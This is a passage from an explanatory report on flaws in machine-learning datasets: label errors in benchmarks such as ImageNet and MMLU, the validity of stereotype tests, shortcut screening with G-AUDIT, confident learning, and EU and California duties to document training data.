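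Researchers have continued to use German Credit despite the error. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, study how far a company could change a model after passing an audit, and their experiments use gender as the protected attribute in this dataset. The error doesn't affect their mathematical results, which hold for any two groups, but the gender experiments can't support conclusions about men and women. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing borrowers by age, which the dataset does record, though its results still describe lending half a century ago.

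### Wrong labels in standard tests

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for plain labeling mistakes in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers checked each one, or each one in a sample if there were too many to check them all. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten test sets.

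| Test set | Content | Labels found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.9% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.9% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.1% |

These are minimum figures, because workers saw only labels that the algorithm had flagged. When experts checked a sample of ImageNet's unflagged images, they judged 16% of the labels wrong, which would bring the total close to 20%. But more than half of those labels named an object that was in the photograph along with another one. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, counts such labels as correct and, using a complete relabelling of the 50,000 images, puts the error rate at 11.1%. An older relabelling gives 15.7%. The two relabellings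 agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images, so the error rate depends partly on what counts as a correct label.

Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, but nearly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks had learned the annotators' systematic mistakes, as Model B does in the example above. The reversal may be exaggerated, because another network in ResNet-18's family had proposed the corrections for people to check, which would favour similar models.

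Wrong labels matter more in benchmarks made deliberately hard. When models do well on a test, developers often build a harder one from the examples that models still get wrong. A model also "fails" when its answer is right and the label is wrong, so this selection collects mistakes. If $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels at the start, $c$ the share of wrongly labelled images that the selection keeps, and $f$ the share of all images it keeps, the share of wrong labels in the new test is

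$$\theta=\frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet and selected the 1,892 images, or 3.8% of the total, that all of them got wrong. Of the selected images that people could judge, 61% had a wrong label. The selection had therefore kept about 21% of the wrongly labelled images but under 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the selected images had one clearly labelled object that no model could name, which is the kind of hard image that a test built from model failures is supposed to contain.

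Label error rates vary across published benchmarks. Among the images that ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet, 32% have no correct label. In ImageNet-A, where people also selected the images, the rate is about 10%, no higher than in ImageNet itself. Rescoring the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard changed the best model's accuracy by about one point and moved models in the top ten by up to two places. Even a high error rate may therefore have little effect on rankings if the errors affect all the models similarly.

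Language benchmarks have the same problem. MMLU, the test of general knowledge used in the experiments on repeated training, covers 57 subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports a check by 14 experts of 100 questions from each subject. It estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty, because the recorded answer is wrong, the question is unclear, or several answers or none are correct. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty. One recorded answer was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

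They report that removing the faulty virology questions moved Llama 3.1 405B from 16th place to first. This change is less dramatic than it sounds because only 43 questions remained, a single question separated first place from fifth, and the first ranking covered many more models than the second. Some of the other changes can't come from removing faulty questions alone. For example, GPT-4's accuracy on human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%, which would require most of the original questions to be faulty. The earlier scores came from a separate evaluation, so differences in how the two were run may be responsible.

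Rescoring the same answers against corrected labels gives clearer evidence. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) does this for the task of identifying which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. GPT-5.5's answers scored 85.4% against the original labels, 91.8% against a first correction and 95.6% against a second. The second correction raised the scores of systems trained specifically for the task only slightly, so how they compare with GPT-5.5 depends on the labels used. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42% of the examples it checked from two tests of translating English into formal logic. Correcting them raised models' accuracy by 11 to 23 points.

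Wrong labels can also hide a model's real failures. If 5% of a test's labels are wrong, a developer may assume that a model scoring 95% has nothing left to learn. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from 15 benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity. The leading models of the time still failed some simple tasks, including primary-school maths problems.

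Faulty questions are most likely to change a ranking when scores are close. In *BenchMarker*, removing badly written questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks moved ten models by up to two places in the rankings, more than removing questions at random. A developer choosing between two checkpoints of one model, which may differ by less than a point, has more reason to worry about faulty questions than one comparing models ten points apart.

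### What a stereotype test measures

In stereotype tests, the right answer itself may be unclear. In 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined four of these tests in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, including CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which Yahia and colleagues used to track bias through training. The tests assume that a model's preference for one sentence of a pair reveals a stereotype.

Many items did not support that assumption. Some contained no harmful stereotype, or none that the researchers could identify. Others changed more than the group, so a model could prefer one sentence for an unrelated reason. Some contrasted groups that are not real alternatives, and some had grammar or spelling mistakes. To take an invented example, a model might give "We ate Norwegian salmon" a higher probability than "We ate Peruvian salmon". That preference would be harmless, and would probably arise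 because the first phrase is more common.

Invalid test items can hide a bias or create the appearance of one. Suppose 40% of a test's items are invalid. A model that prefers the stereotype in 70% of the valid pairs and has no consistent preference in the invalid ones scores 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%, which understates its bias. Another model has no preference in the valid pairs, but chooses the supposedly stereotyped sentence in 65% of the invalid ones because that sentence uses more common words. It scores 56%, which looks like a mild bias.

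In 2022, Aurélie Névéol and colleagues published a revised CrowS-Pairs while adapting the test to French. They corrected some of the English pairs, including ones whose sentences differed in more than the group mentioned or that had the wrong category of bias, and added about 210 new pairs to the original 1,508. Yahia and colleagues' figure of 1,677 matches the revised version, so the faults found in 2021 probably affect their results less than if they had used the original. But most of the pairs still come from American crowd workers, so the test may miss stereotypes that a model has absorbed from other countries.

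A score near 50% can be misleading even when a model has learned a lot about the groups, because the model may rate stereotypes as more likely than their opposites for some groups and less likely for others. Scoring each category separately can reveal this if each has enough pairs.

These tests are most useful for comparing versions of one model on the same items, especially when researchers also check which items changed. They don't show how a model will treat people. To find out whether a system judges job applicants differently by sex, a developer has to give it applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare its decisions.

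## How to audit a dataset

A test set taken from a flawed collection shares its flaws, so developers also need to examine the data directly. A dataset audit is a systematic check of what a dataset contains and omits, which attributes occur together in it, and how old it is. The table lists six steps, starting with those that take the fewest resources. These early steps produce inputs for the later ones, such as a list of attributes to measure.

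| Step | Needs | Yields | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the task and population | People who know how the model will be used | A standard for judging the data | Anything visible only in the data |
| Count groups, places, languages and dates | Recorded attributes and a reference population | Scarce and absent groups | Attributes nobody recorded |
| Measure associations | Attributes, labels and inputs | A ranked list of possible shortcuts | Whether a model uses them |
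| Check the labels | A trained model and human reviewers | Suspect labels and error rates by group | Mistakes the model and reviewers share |
| Check age and validity | Dates and earlier versions | Superseded material | Undated text and unannounced changes |
| Test the effect on a model | Repeated training runs | The effect of one flaw on one kind of model | Effects on other models |

### The task and the population

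An auditor starts by writing down what the model will predict, for whom, where and when, and how people will use the prediction. A dataset that suits one use may not suit another. A skin-cancer dataset for hospital dermatologists should represent the patients other doctors refer to them, while one for a smartphone app should include the ordinary moles of people who have never seen a dermatologist.

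The statement should also define each category and the quantity the label stands for. Labelling errors are frequent in RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents sorted by type. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) traces them to unspecified category boundaries. Without definitions of "letter" and "memo", for example, reviewers can't settle which of the two a document is.

### Counts against a reference population

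The simplest measure of representation divides a group's share of the dataset by its share of the population. If 300 of 10,000 photographs (3%) show very dark skin, and 15% of the clinic's patients have it, the ratio is 0.2. The auditor should also report the count of 300, because a model may need a minimum number of examples whatever their share.

Each attribute added to a combination leaves fewer examples in each group. Two sexes, four age bands, six skin types, five clinics and two diagnoses make 480 combinations, so 10,000 photographs give an average of about 21 each, and many combinations will have none. An auditor therefore has to choose which combinations matter for the task.

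The reference population also needs checking. Census figures suit an app for the general public but not a clinic with mostly elderly patients. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, propose a staged audit of hospital and insurance records that checks the reference figures for bias before using them. They also mark information that a source never recorded, so nobody mistakes a missing test for a normal result.

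Datasets often lack the demographic data an auditor would need to count. Kennedy, writing for the trade outlet HealthITAnalytics, reports that University of Maryland researchers found no demographic data in most of the crowd-sourced datasets used for medical-imaging competitions. For web text, auditors can use a program to estimate the share of each language and dialect, though the program's errors carry over into the counts. A random sample is usually enough. A sample of 10,000 documents estimates any share to within about one percentage point, but it would include only about ten documents in a dialect that makes up 0.1% of the corpus.

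### Associations and G-AUDIT

ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes skin photographs from two clinics. One mainly treated people at high risk of skin cancer and regularly put a ruler in its photographs to track a lesion's growth. The other was a general practice with far fewer cancers and a different camera. A model trained on both could learn to treat the ruler or the camera as a sign of cancer.

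G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing) screens a dataset for such shortcuts before anyone trains the intended model. The method, described in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak et al., 2025), scores each recorded attribute on two measures. *Utility* is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label, and *detectability* is how well a model can predict the attribute from the input. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut, unless it has a real bearing on the answer.

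Utility is the mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$:

$$\text{utility}=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A),\qquad H(Y)=-\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, or its uncertainty in bits, and $H(Y\mid A)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose a dataset has 500 malignant and 500 benign photographs, and a ruler appears in 80% of the malignant ones and 20% of the benign ones.

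| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 400 | 100 |
| No ruler | 100 | 400 |

The two diagnoses are equally common, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. Among photographs with a ruler, 80% are malignant, so the remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits. The same amount remains for photographs without one. The ruler's utility is 1 − 0.72, or about 0.28 bits. This is also the average PMI over the four cells, weighted by the number of photographs in each. It is enough for a model that used only the ruler to be right 80% of the time.

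To measure detectability, the auditors train a separate model to predict the attribute from the input. They divide the data into parts and hold out each in turn, so every prediction is for an example the model did not train on. They then compute the mutual information between the attribute and the predictions.

A high score can be misleading if the attribute and label are linked. A network that recognised cancer perfectly but could not detect rulers would still predict "ruler" correctly 80% of the time, by predicting it for every malignant photograph. Drenkow and colleagues avoid this by training one attribute model on malignant cases and another on benign ones, so that neither can infer the ruler from the diagnosis.

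Auditors don't split the data by outcome when the inputs help determine that outcome, as when vital signs predict death. Splitting would then make unrelated things look related. For example, if both injuries and disease can kill, a patient who died without injuries is more likely to have had a disease than one who died with them, even if injuries and disease are unrelated among patients in general.

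### What G-AUDIT found in three kinds of data

The image test used ISIC 2019, a training set of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, but excluded photographs with missing attributes. Drenkow and colleagues rescaled the scores to correct for chance and for how varied each attribute is.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
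| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The riskiest attributes described the photographs rather than the patients. The original height and width were probably proxies for the camera or clinic, and a network could detect them even after the researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions.

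The text test used 5,201 passages from medical records. Experts had labelled the passages for three kinds of stigmatising language about patients. For two of the three, the medical specialty that produced the record had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. That doesn't rule out unequal treatment, because the specialties' patients differed greatly by race and sex. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

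The third dataset was a table of 34,386 intensive-care records for predicting death. Many of the most detectable potential shortcuts were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature, which may reflect how a ward works as much as how ill the patient is. Ventilator use was also highly detectable, but ventilators go to very sick people, so a clinician might well consider it a legitimate predictor. The scores can't distinguish shortcuts from legitimate predictors, and Drenkow and colleagues say auditors still need expert judgement.

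The scores also don't measure how much damage a shortcut could do. To estimate this, the researchers added an artificial mark that a model could always detect, varied how closely it matched the label, and tested models on data with the match reversed. When the mark's utility equaled that of the riskiest ISIC attributes, AUC fell by about 0.2. A utility of 0.05 is a weak link. If the diagnoses are equally common, it corresponds to a mark that matches the diagnosis in about 63% of cases. The estimate is a worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect and their links with the label rarely reverse completely.

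The method grew out of Data AUDIT (2023), which provides the better test of whether the scores predict harm. Pavlak and colleagues compressed pictures of skin lesions and tried 36 combinations of artificial flaws and strengths of association with the diagnosis. The screen classed 32 as visible. The other four all used very light compression and had almost no effect on the models. Among flaws with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger drops in AUC (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80). Pavlak and colleagues also tested an invented flaw that left no trace in the images. Networks appeared to detect it when it was linked to the diagnosis, but the score that controlled for diagnosis correctly stayed near zero.

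G-AUDIT, a collaboration between Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions a skin-cancer model that gave 40% more false positives when clinicians had drawn on the skin. In the 2023 screen of HAM10000, ink marks ranked last of four attributes. The same attribute can be a serious shortcut in one dataset and a minor one in another, so each dataset needs its own audit.

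Even when an attribute has a low utility score, an auditor should count the examples in each group, because the score does not show whether a group is underrepresented. Skin colour scored zero in ISIC 2019 because it gave almost no information about the diagnosis. It would score the same if the dataset had only ten photographs of dark skin and malignancy were equally common in all skin tones.

### Confident learning and the labels

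Reviewers can't recheck millions of labels, so they need a way to choose which ones to examine. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) introduced the most widely known method, which is available in the free program Cleanlab. The method compares the labels with a model's predictions in five stages.

1. Divide the data into parts, four in their experiments. Train a model on all but one part and predict the held-out part, until every example has predictions from a model that never trained on it.
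2. For each class, average the probability the model gives that class over the examples that carry its label. This is the class's threshold.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. If there are none, leave the example out.
4. Count the results in a table of given labels against probable true ones. Examples where the two differ are suspected errors.
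5. Rank the suspects by how much more probable the other class is, then review or remove them.

Suppose a photograph is labelled "fox", and the thresholds are 0.6 for foxes and 0.8 for dogs. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.85, the photograph counts as a probable dog. If it gives 0.55 for "dog" and 0.45 for "fox", neither class reaches its threshold, so the photograph counts as neither. Separate thresholds also allow for models that are consistently overconfident about some classes.

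The table also gives an estimate of the total number of errors. Suppose 1,000 photographs are labelled "fox" and the method classifies 800 of them, 720 as foxes and 80 as dogs. Scaling up to all 1,000 gives about 100 mislabelled dogs.

The proportion of flagged labels that are actually wrong depends heavily on the dataset. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) ran Cleanlab on three image collections with different shares of wrong labels.

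| Share of labels that are wrong | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ImageNet-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.5% | 52.9% | 25.4% |
| 10% | 97.7% | 62.5% | 39.7% |
| 20% | 98.6% | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| 40% | 99.1% | 72.4% | 72.9% |

Each percentage is the share of flagged labels that were wrong. Cleanlab found about 85% of the errors in ImageNet-100. If 500 of 10,000 labels were wrong, it would flag about 1,670 labels and find 425 of the errors. Reviewers would find a mistake in about one in four flagged labels, compared with one in 20 if they checked labels at random. But a developer who deleted every flagged example would also delete about 1,250 correct ones.

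Real labelling errors are harder to find than artificial ones. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested several methods on real errors in labelled boxes around objects and found that all of them performed poorly compared with earlier results on artificial errors. A crude method that flagged very widely found nearly all the errors, but only 0.4% to 2% of its flags were correct. Relabelling may also miss an error or introduce a new one, as *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) points out.

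In confident learning, Northcutt and colleagues also assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, so a harmless post is equally likely to be mislabelled whoever wrote it. Biased labels break this assumption. If annotators mark harmless posts in African American Language (AAL) as offensive more often than other harmless posts, a model trained on their labels learns to do the same. Its predictions then agree with the wrong labels, so the method flags few of them. This happened with RVL-CDIP, where the errors were so frequent and consistent that the model learned them and predicted them with high confidence. Only human review could establish the error rate.

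The method may also flag examples that counteract a shortcut. In Waterbirds, a network that relied on the background would confidently classify a waterbird on land as a landbird. The image's correct label would then look like a mistake, and automatic cleaning could remove some of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) adapts confident learning to compare groups by estimating how often annotators drew outlines too large or too small in each group's images. These estimates are approximate without independently checked outlines, because a model may just be worse at one group's images.

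A better check is to draw a random sample from each group, including labels the program did not flag, and have qualified people relabel it without seeing the original answers. If they find no errors among 100 labels, the true error rate is probably below 3%. Proxy labels such as medical costs may all be recorded correctly and still misrepresent the quantity they stand for, so the reviewers have to measure that quantity itself.

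### Document dates and versions

For each document in a text dataset, an auditor should record up to three dates: when someone last revised it, when a crawl collected it, and when its content stopped applying, if it has. The collection date alone is a poor guide to the age of the content, because new crawls contain old pages.

When a source publishes dated versions, an auditor can match each copy in the dataset to the version it most resembles. Cheng and colleagues did this with Wikipedia to explain models' effective cutoffs. Suppose a 2026 corpus contains 200 copies of a medical guideline. If 130 match the 2015 version, 50 match the 2021 version and 20 match the current 2025 version, then 90% of the copies are out of date, even if a crawler collected all of them in 2026.

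Most revisions leave much of the text in place, so that doesn't make 90% of the advice wrong. The next step is to list the passages that changed and count how many copies have the old wording of each. For a withdrawn kidney formula, this would mean searching for the old multiplier and reading a sample of the results, because some pages quote it only to criticise it. The curators can then remove the outdated passages, add the date when each stopped applying, or include more copies of the current version.

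For tables and images, the auditor can compare data from different periods. If the share of borrowers who repaid changed between 2015 and 2025 among people with similar incomes, the relation between input and label has changed, and the older records may mislead a model. Training a model on the earlier years and testing it on the later ones measures the effect. The auditor should also include the date among the attributes tested for associations. Year of collection had the highest utility of any attribute in ISIC 2019, perhaps because different clinics contributed photographs in different years.

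These checks require dates. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An planned to check for changes over time but could not, because the public hospital data did not include the year of each visit. Dates can also be wrong, and many facts change without an official revision, so the auditor has to check some time-sensitive facts against current sources.

### Testing whether the flaw matters

The most direct way to test a suspicion from the earlier steps is to train the model twice, once on the original data and once with the suspected flaw removed, and compare the results.

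Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, audited GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training models to reason. The correct options came from real documents and a language model had written the wrong ones, so a model could learn to choose whichever option looked human-written. Xin first trained a classifier to identify the correct options from five surface features, such as the share of rare words. Its AUROC was 0.562, barely better than guessing.

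Xin then used a language model to rewrite every option, right and wrong. For programming questions, Xin changed only the style, because each wrong option was the correct code with one small deliberate mistake, which a full rewrite might have fixed. Xin trained one small model on the original questions and another on an equal number of rewritten ones. In the final test, Xin put one original wrong option back among the rewritten ones. A model that preferred the original style should have lost accuracy.

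The model trained on the original data lost 2.1 percentage points, and the other lost 2.7. Xin concludes that a dataset can have a detectable flaw that a model doesn't exploit. This is sound in principle, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Each model trained only once and briefly. They scored 28% and 30% on the original questions, where guessing scores 25%, so neither had learned much about the task or any shortcut. With 900 test questions, each score also has a margin of error of nearly three points.

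The design is still worth copying. Removing examples shrinks the dataset, so the comparison model should be trained on data with an equal number of examples removed at random. Each version also needs several runs. If scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, which could easily hide a real effect of one point. With five runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to 0.6. Testing three suspected flaws against a common control, with five runs each, would take 20 training runs. That is not feasible for a large language model, so developers either use smaller models or restart training from a late checkpoint, as Nadkarni and colleagues did when they switched pronouns.

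*Influence estimates* avoid retraining. In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted an older statistical method to estimate how a trained model's loss on a test example would change if one training example were removed:

$$\Delta\ell_{\text{test}}\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell_{\text{test}}^{\top}\,C^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

Here $\nabla\ell_i$ describes how the loss on training example $i$ changes as the model's parameters change, $\nabla\ell_{\text{test}}$ is the same for the test example, and $C$ describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained model. A positive result means removing the training example would make the prediction worse. The method needs one trained model and can rank every training example, but $C$ has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so large models require rough approximations.

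The estimates are also less reliable for large groups of examples, because the method adds up each example's estimated effect on the original model and ignores how the model changes as examples are removed. In the sensor example, the right correction is 10 for Group A and 20 for Group B. Suppose 95 readings come from Group A and five from Group B, which gives a trained correction of 10.5. The method predicts that removing one Group B reading will shift the correction by −0.095, and the true shift is −0.096. It predicts a shift of −0.475 for removing all five, and the true shift is −0.5. But if the groups are equal in size, the trained correction is 15, and removing all of Group B shifts it by −5, twice the −2.5 that the method predicts.

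In 2020, Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found that influence-function estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. The estimates are best used to pick out a few examples for people to read. A decision to drop a whole source should be based on retraining the model without it.

### Attributes nobody recorded

G-AUDIT can test only attributes that someone has recorded. To help find others, a program can search for groups of similar examples on which a trained model does unusually badly, and people can then examine what the examples have in common. *Mining the Minoria* (2024) uses this approach to look for unknown, underrepresented groups on which a model performs badly, without any demographic labels. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) suggests using such a search to propose attributes, then mapping which parts of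 the images are linked to each. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) also tests which image regions a model relies on, without requiring anyone to mark the shortcut beforehand.

Some of these maps work best on images that share the same layout, such as chest X-rays, and less well on images of birds or skin lesions. Searching many subsets also produces false alarms. If a model errs on 5% of all images and a program checks 1,000 random subsets of 50 images, about three of them will have error rates of 16% or more by chance, so auditors need to confirm any discovery on new data.

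If a shortcut works on every example in the test set, looking for mistakes there won't reveal it. The shortcut in the fake-news corpus was discovered because Verma knew how the makers had collected the articles. An account of who collected the data, with what equipment and under which rules, may reveal more than another program would.

### Errors in automatic demographic labels

When a dataset has no demographic labels, auditors can use a program to predict them, but the errors do the most damage to small groups. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example from job advertisements, in which a classifier looked for the 60 that offered remote work among 3,562. It missed 44 of the 60 and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 3,502, a false positive rate of only 0.3%. Yet 10 of the 26 advertisements it flagged, or 38%, were wrong. If 1,403 of the advertisements had offered remote work, the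 same error rates would have made fewer than 2% of the flagged ones wrong.

When a program guesses people's groups, its mistakes can also hide a gap the audit was meant to find. Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of Group A and 20% of Group B, and 38% of the people labelled as Group B belong to Group A. The measured error rate for Group B is then 0.62 × 20% + 0.38 × 5%, or about 14%, and the gap appears to be nine points instead of 15. An auditor who has checked a sample by hand can correct for this, but only if the program's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, and a blurred photograph may well cause both kinds of mistake.

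### The privacy and dignity of the people labelled

Labelling people can harm them even when the labels are correct. A file that links names or faces to ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation could leak or help someone discriminate. The people in web datasets have rarely agreed to appear there, let alone to be classified.

In 2018, the researcher Os Keyes argued that automatic gender recognition treats gender as binary and as something a machine can read from the body, which leaves no place for many transgender people. Calling the label "perceived gender", as the annotation of LAION-400M does, is more accurate, but the person being labeled still has no say in it. Race labels have the same problem and are less consistent.

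Buolamwini and Gebru had to label sex and skin type to find that commercial software failed on darker-skinned women. Refusing to collect such labels protects people from being classified, but it also makes discrimination harder to detect. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, tries to accommodate both concerns. It allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Developers must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

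Much of the conflict is avoidable, because an audit seldom needs a label for everyone. A random sample of 10,000 images is enough to estimate how many women a collection shows, and the auditor can publish the totals and delete the individual labels. To compare error rates, developers can use a test set such as FHIBE, whose subjects consented and described themselves. Some methods of removing bias, such as worst-group training, need a group label on every training example, so neither approach is enough for them. A developer who uses such a method has to justify the labelling by the harm it would prevent, preferably after consulting the people concerned.

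### Whether a clean audit predicts a fair model

Experiments by Pavlak and colleagues showed that an audit can predict some harms, but they used artificial flaws in one dataset. However, a dataset may still produce an acceptable model even if a count finds few examples from a disadvantaged group. In experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, removing most of such a group's data often made little difference.

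Repairing the problems an audit finds doesn't reliably make predictions fairer. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An reweighted hospital records to match a reference population and marked missing values explicitly. They trained a model to predict which diabetes patients would soon return to hospital, and tested it on 20,203 hospital stays. The largest difference between racial groups in how often the model predicted a return fell from 0.206 to 0.124. But another measure, which compares the groups' error rates and equals 1 when they match, worsened from 0.444 to 0.291. On a second dataset, made up of synthetic insurance claims, the difference in predicted returns rose slightly, from 0.693 to 0.730.

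A model can also acquire biases that no audit of its final training set could find. A model adapted from a pre-trained one inherits the earlier model's associations, and a model that always predicts the most likely label can turn a small gap in the data into a larger one in its predictions. Even when the dataset is perfectly representative, someone has to choose the threshold for approving a loan or referring a patient, and that choice can give two groups very different error rates.

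## What outsiders can check when the data is closed

Most of these checks require access to the data, which the developers of most leading models don't give outsiders. Customers, researchers and regulators have to rely on what a developer discloses about the data or test the finished model.

### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. A component's datasheet gives its test results and recommended uses. The form for datasets has over fifty questions, according to Fabris and colleagues, on why and how the makers built the dataset, what it contains, how they processed it, and how they will distribute and maintain it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) gives examples. Who paid for the dataset? Is it a sample of a larger set? Does it identify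 subpopulations, for example by gender or race? Did the makers get personal data from the people themselves or from someone else?

Honest answers would expose some of the flaws described in earlier sections. Anyone who read that all the genuine articles in a fake-news corpus came from Reuters could guess what a classifier would learn. But a truthful "no" to the question about subpopulations leaves the reader without any information about who is in the data. Documentation can also be wrong, as when German Credit's reversed the codes for foreign workers.

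The best evidence on how thoroughly developers document their work concerns model cards, which describe models rather than datasets. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis by Liang and colleagues of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 44.2% of models had a card, and the cards often departed from the guidelines on what to include. Documentation may be no better for datasets, because datasheets, the equivalent of model cards, take a lot of work. Fabris and colleagues wrote full datasheets for only three datasets (Adult, COMPAS and German Credit) and used a much shorter form for the rest.

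### EU duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act makes some of this work compulsory for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. Under *Article 10*, their developers must examine training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. They must also take measures against any such biases, identify gaps in the data, and state their assumptions about what the data measures, which would cover a decision to use medical costs as a label for illness.

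Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It sets no limit on the age of the data, though outdated records could fail to meet these requirements.

The EU had planned to apply these duties to hiring and credit systems from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one had appeared by then. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

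The same regulation widened the permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The permission originally covered only developers of high-risk systems. *Art. 4a AI Act* extends it to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI, but does not require the newly covered groups to look for bias. The conditions described earlier, such as deleting the data afterwards, apply to all of them. They must also record why they needed the data and must not share it with other parties, which appears to stop a company from giving it to an outside auditor under this permission. The permission already applies, so developers can prepare before 2027.

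None of this lets the public see the data. Developers document their compliance for regulators and assessment bodies. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documents through a regulator, but a rejected job applicant can't.

### Public summaries of training data

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, only have to publish a summary of the training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), even for models they release for free. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

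California's AB 2013, now *Civil Code section 3111*, covers generative AI systems that are available to Californians and came out in 2022 or later. Developers had to post documentation by 1 January 2026, and must do so again before each new release or substantial modification. Alston Privacy's *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill* notes that "developer" includes a company that substantially modifies someone else's system. The law exempts systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and military systems available only to the federal government.

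| | EU summary | California documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Large public datasets; the top 10% of crawled web domains by amount of content | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Size | One of three bands for each type of data | Number of data points, which may be a range |
| Groups | Languages; a description in words of the places, languages or groups in crawled pages | No item |
| Filters | Measures to remove illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why |
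| Age | Latest collection date; period of the developer's own crawls | Collection period; date of first use |

The Commission says one purpose of the summaries is to show how diverse the data is, which would help companies that build on a model avoid discrimination. But the form does not require a count of any group. Developers need to describe the demographic make-up of the data as a whole only if the information is relevant and "readily available", so a developer who has never measured it can leave it out. The section on illegal content expressly excludes choices about which data to select, for example to make the model more capable, so it does not cover quality classifiers or perplexity filters used for this purpose.

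### What a reader can learn about GPT-5.5

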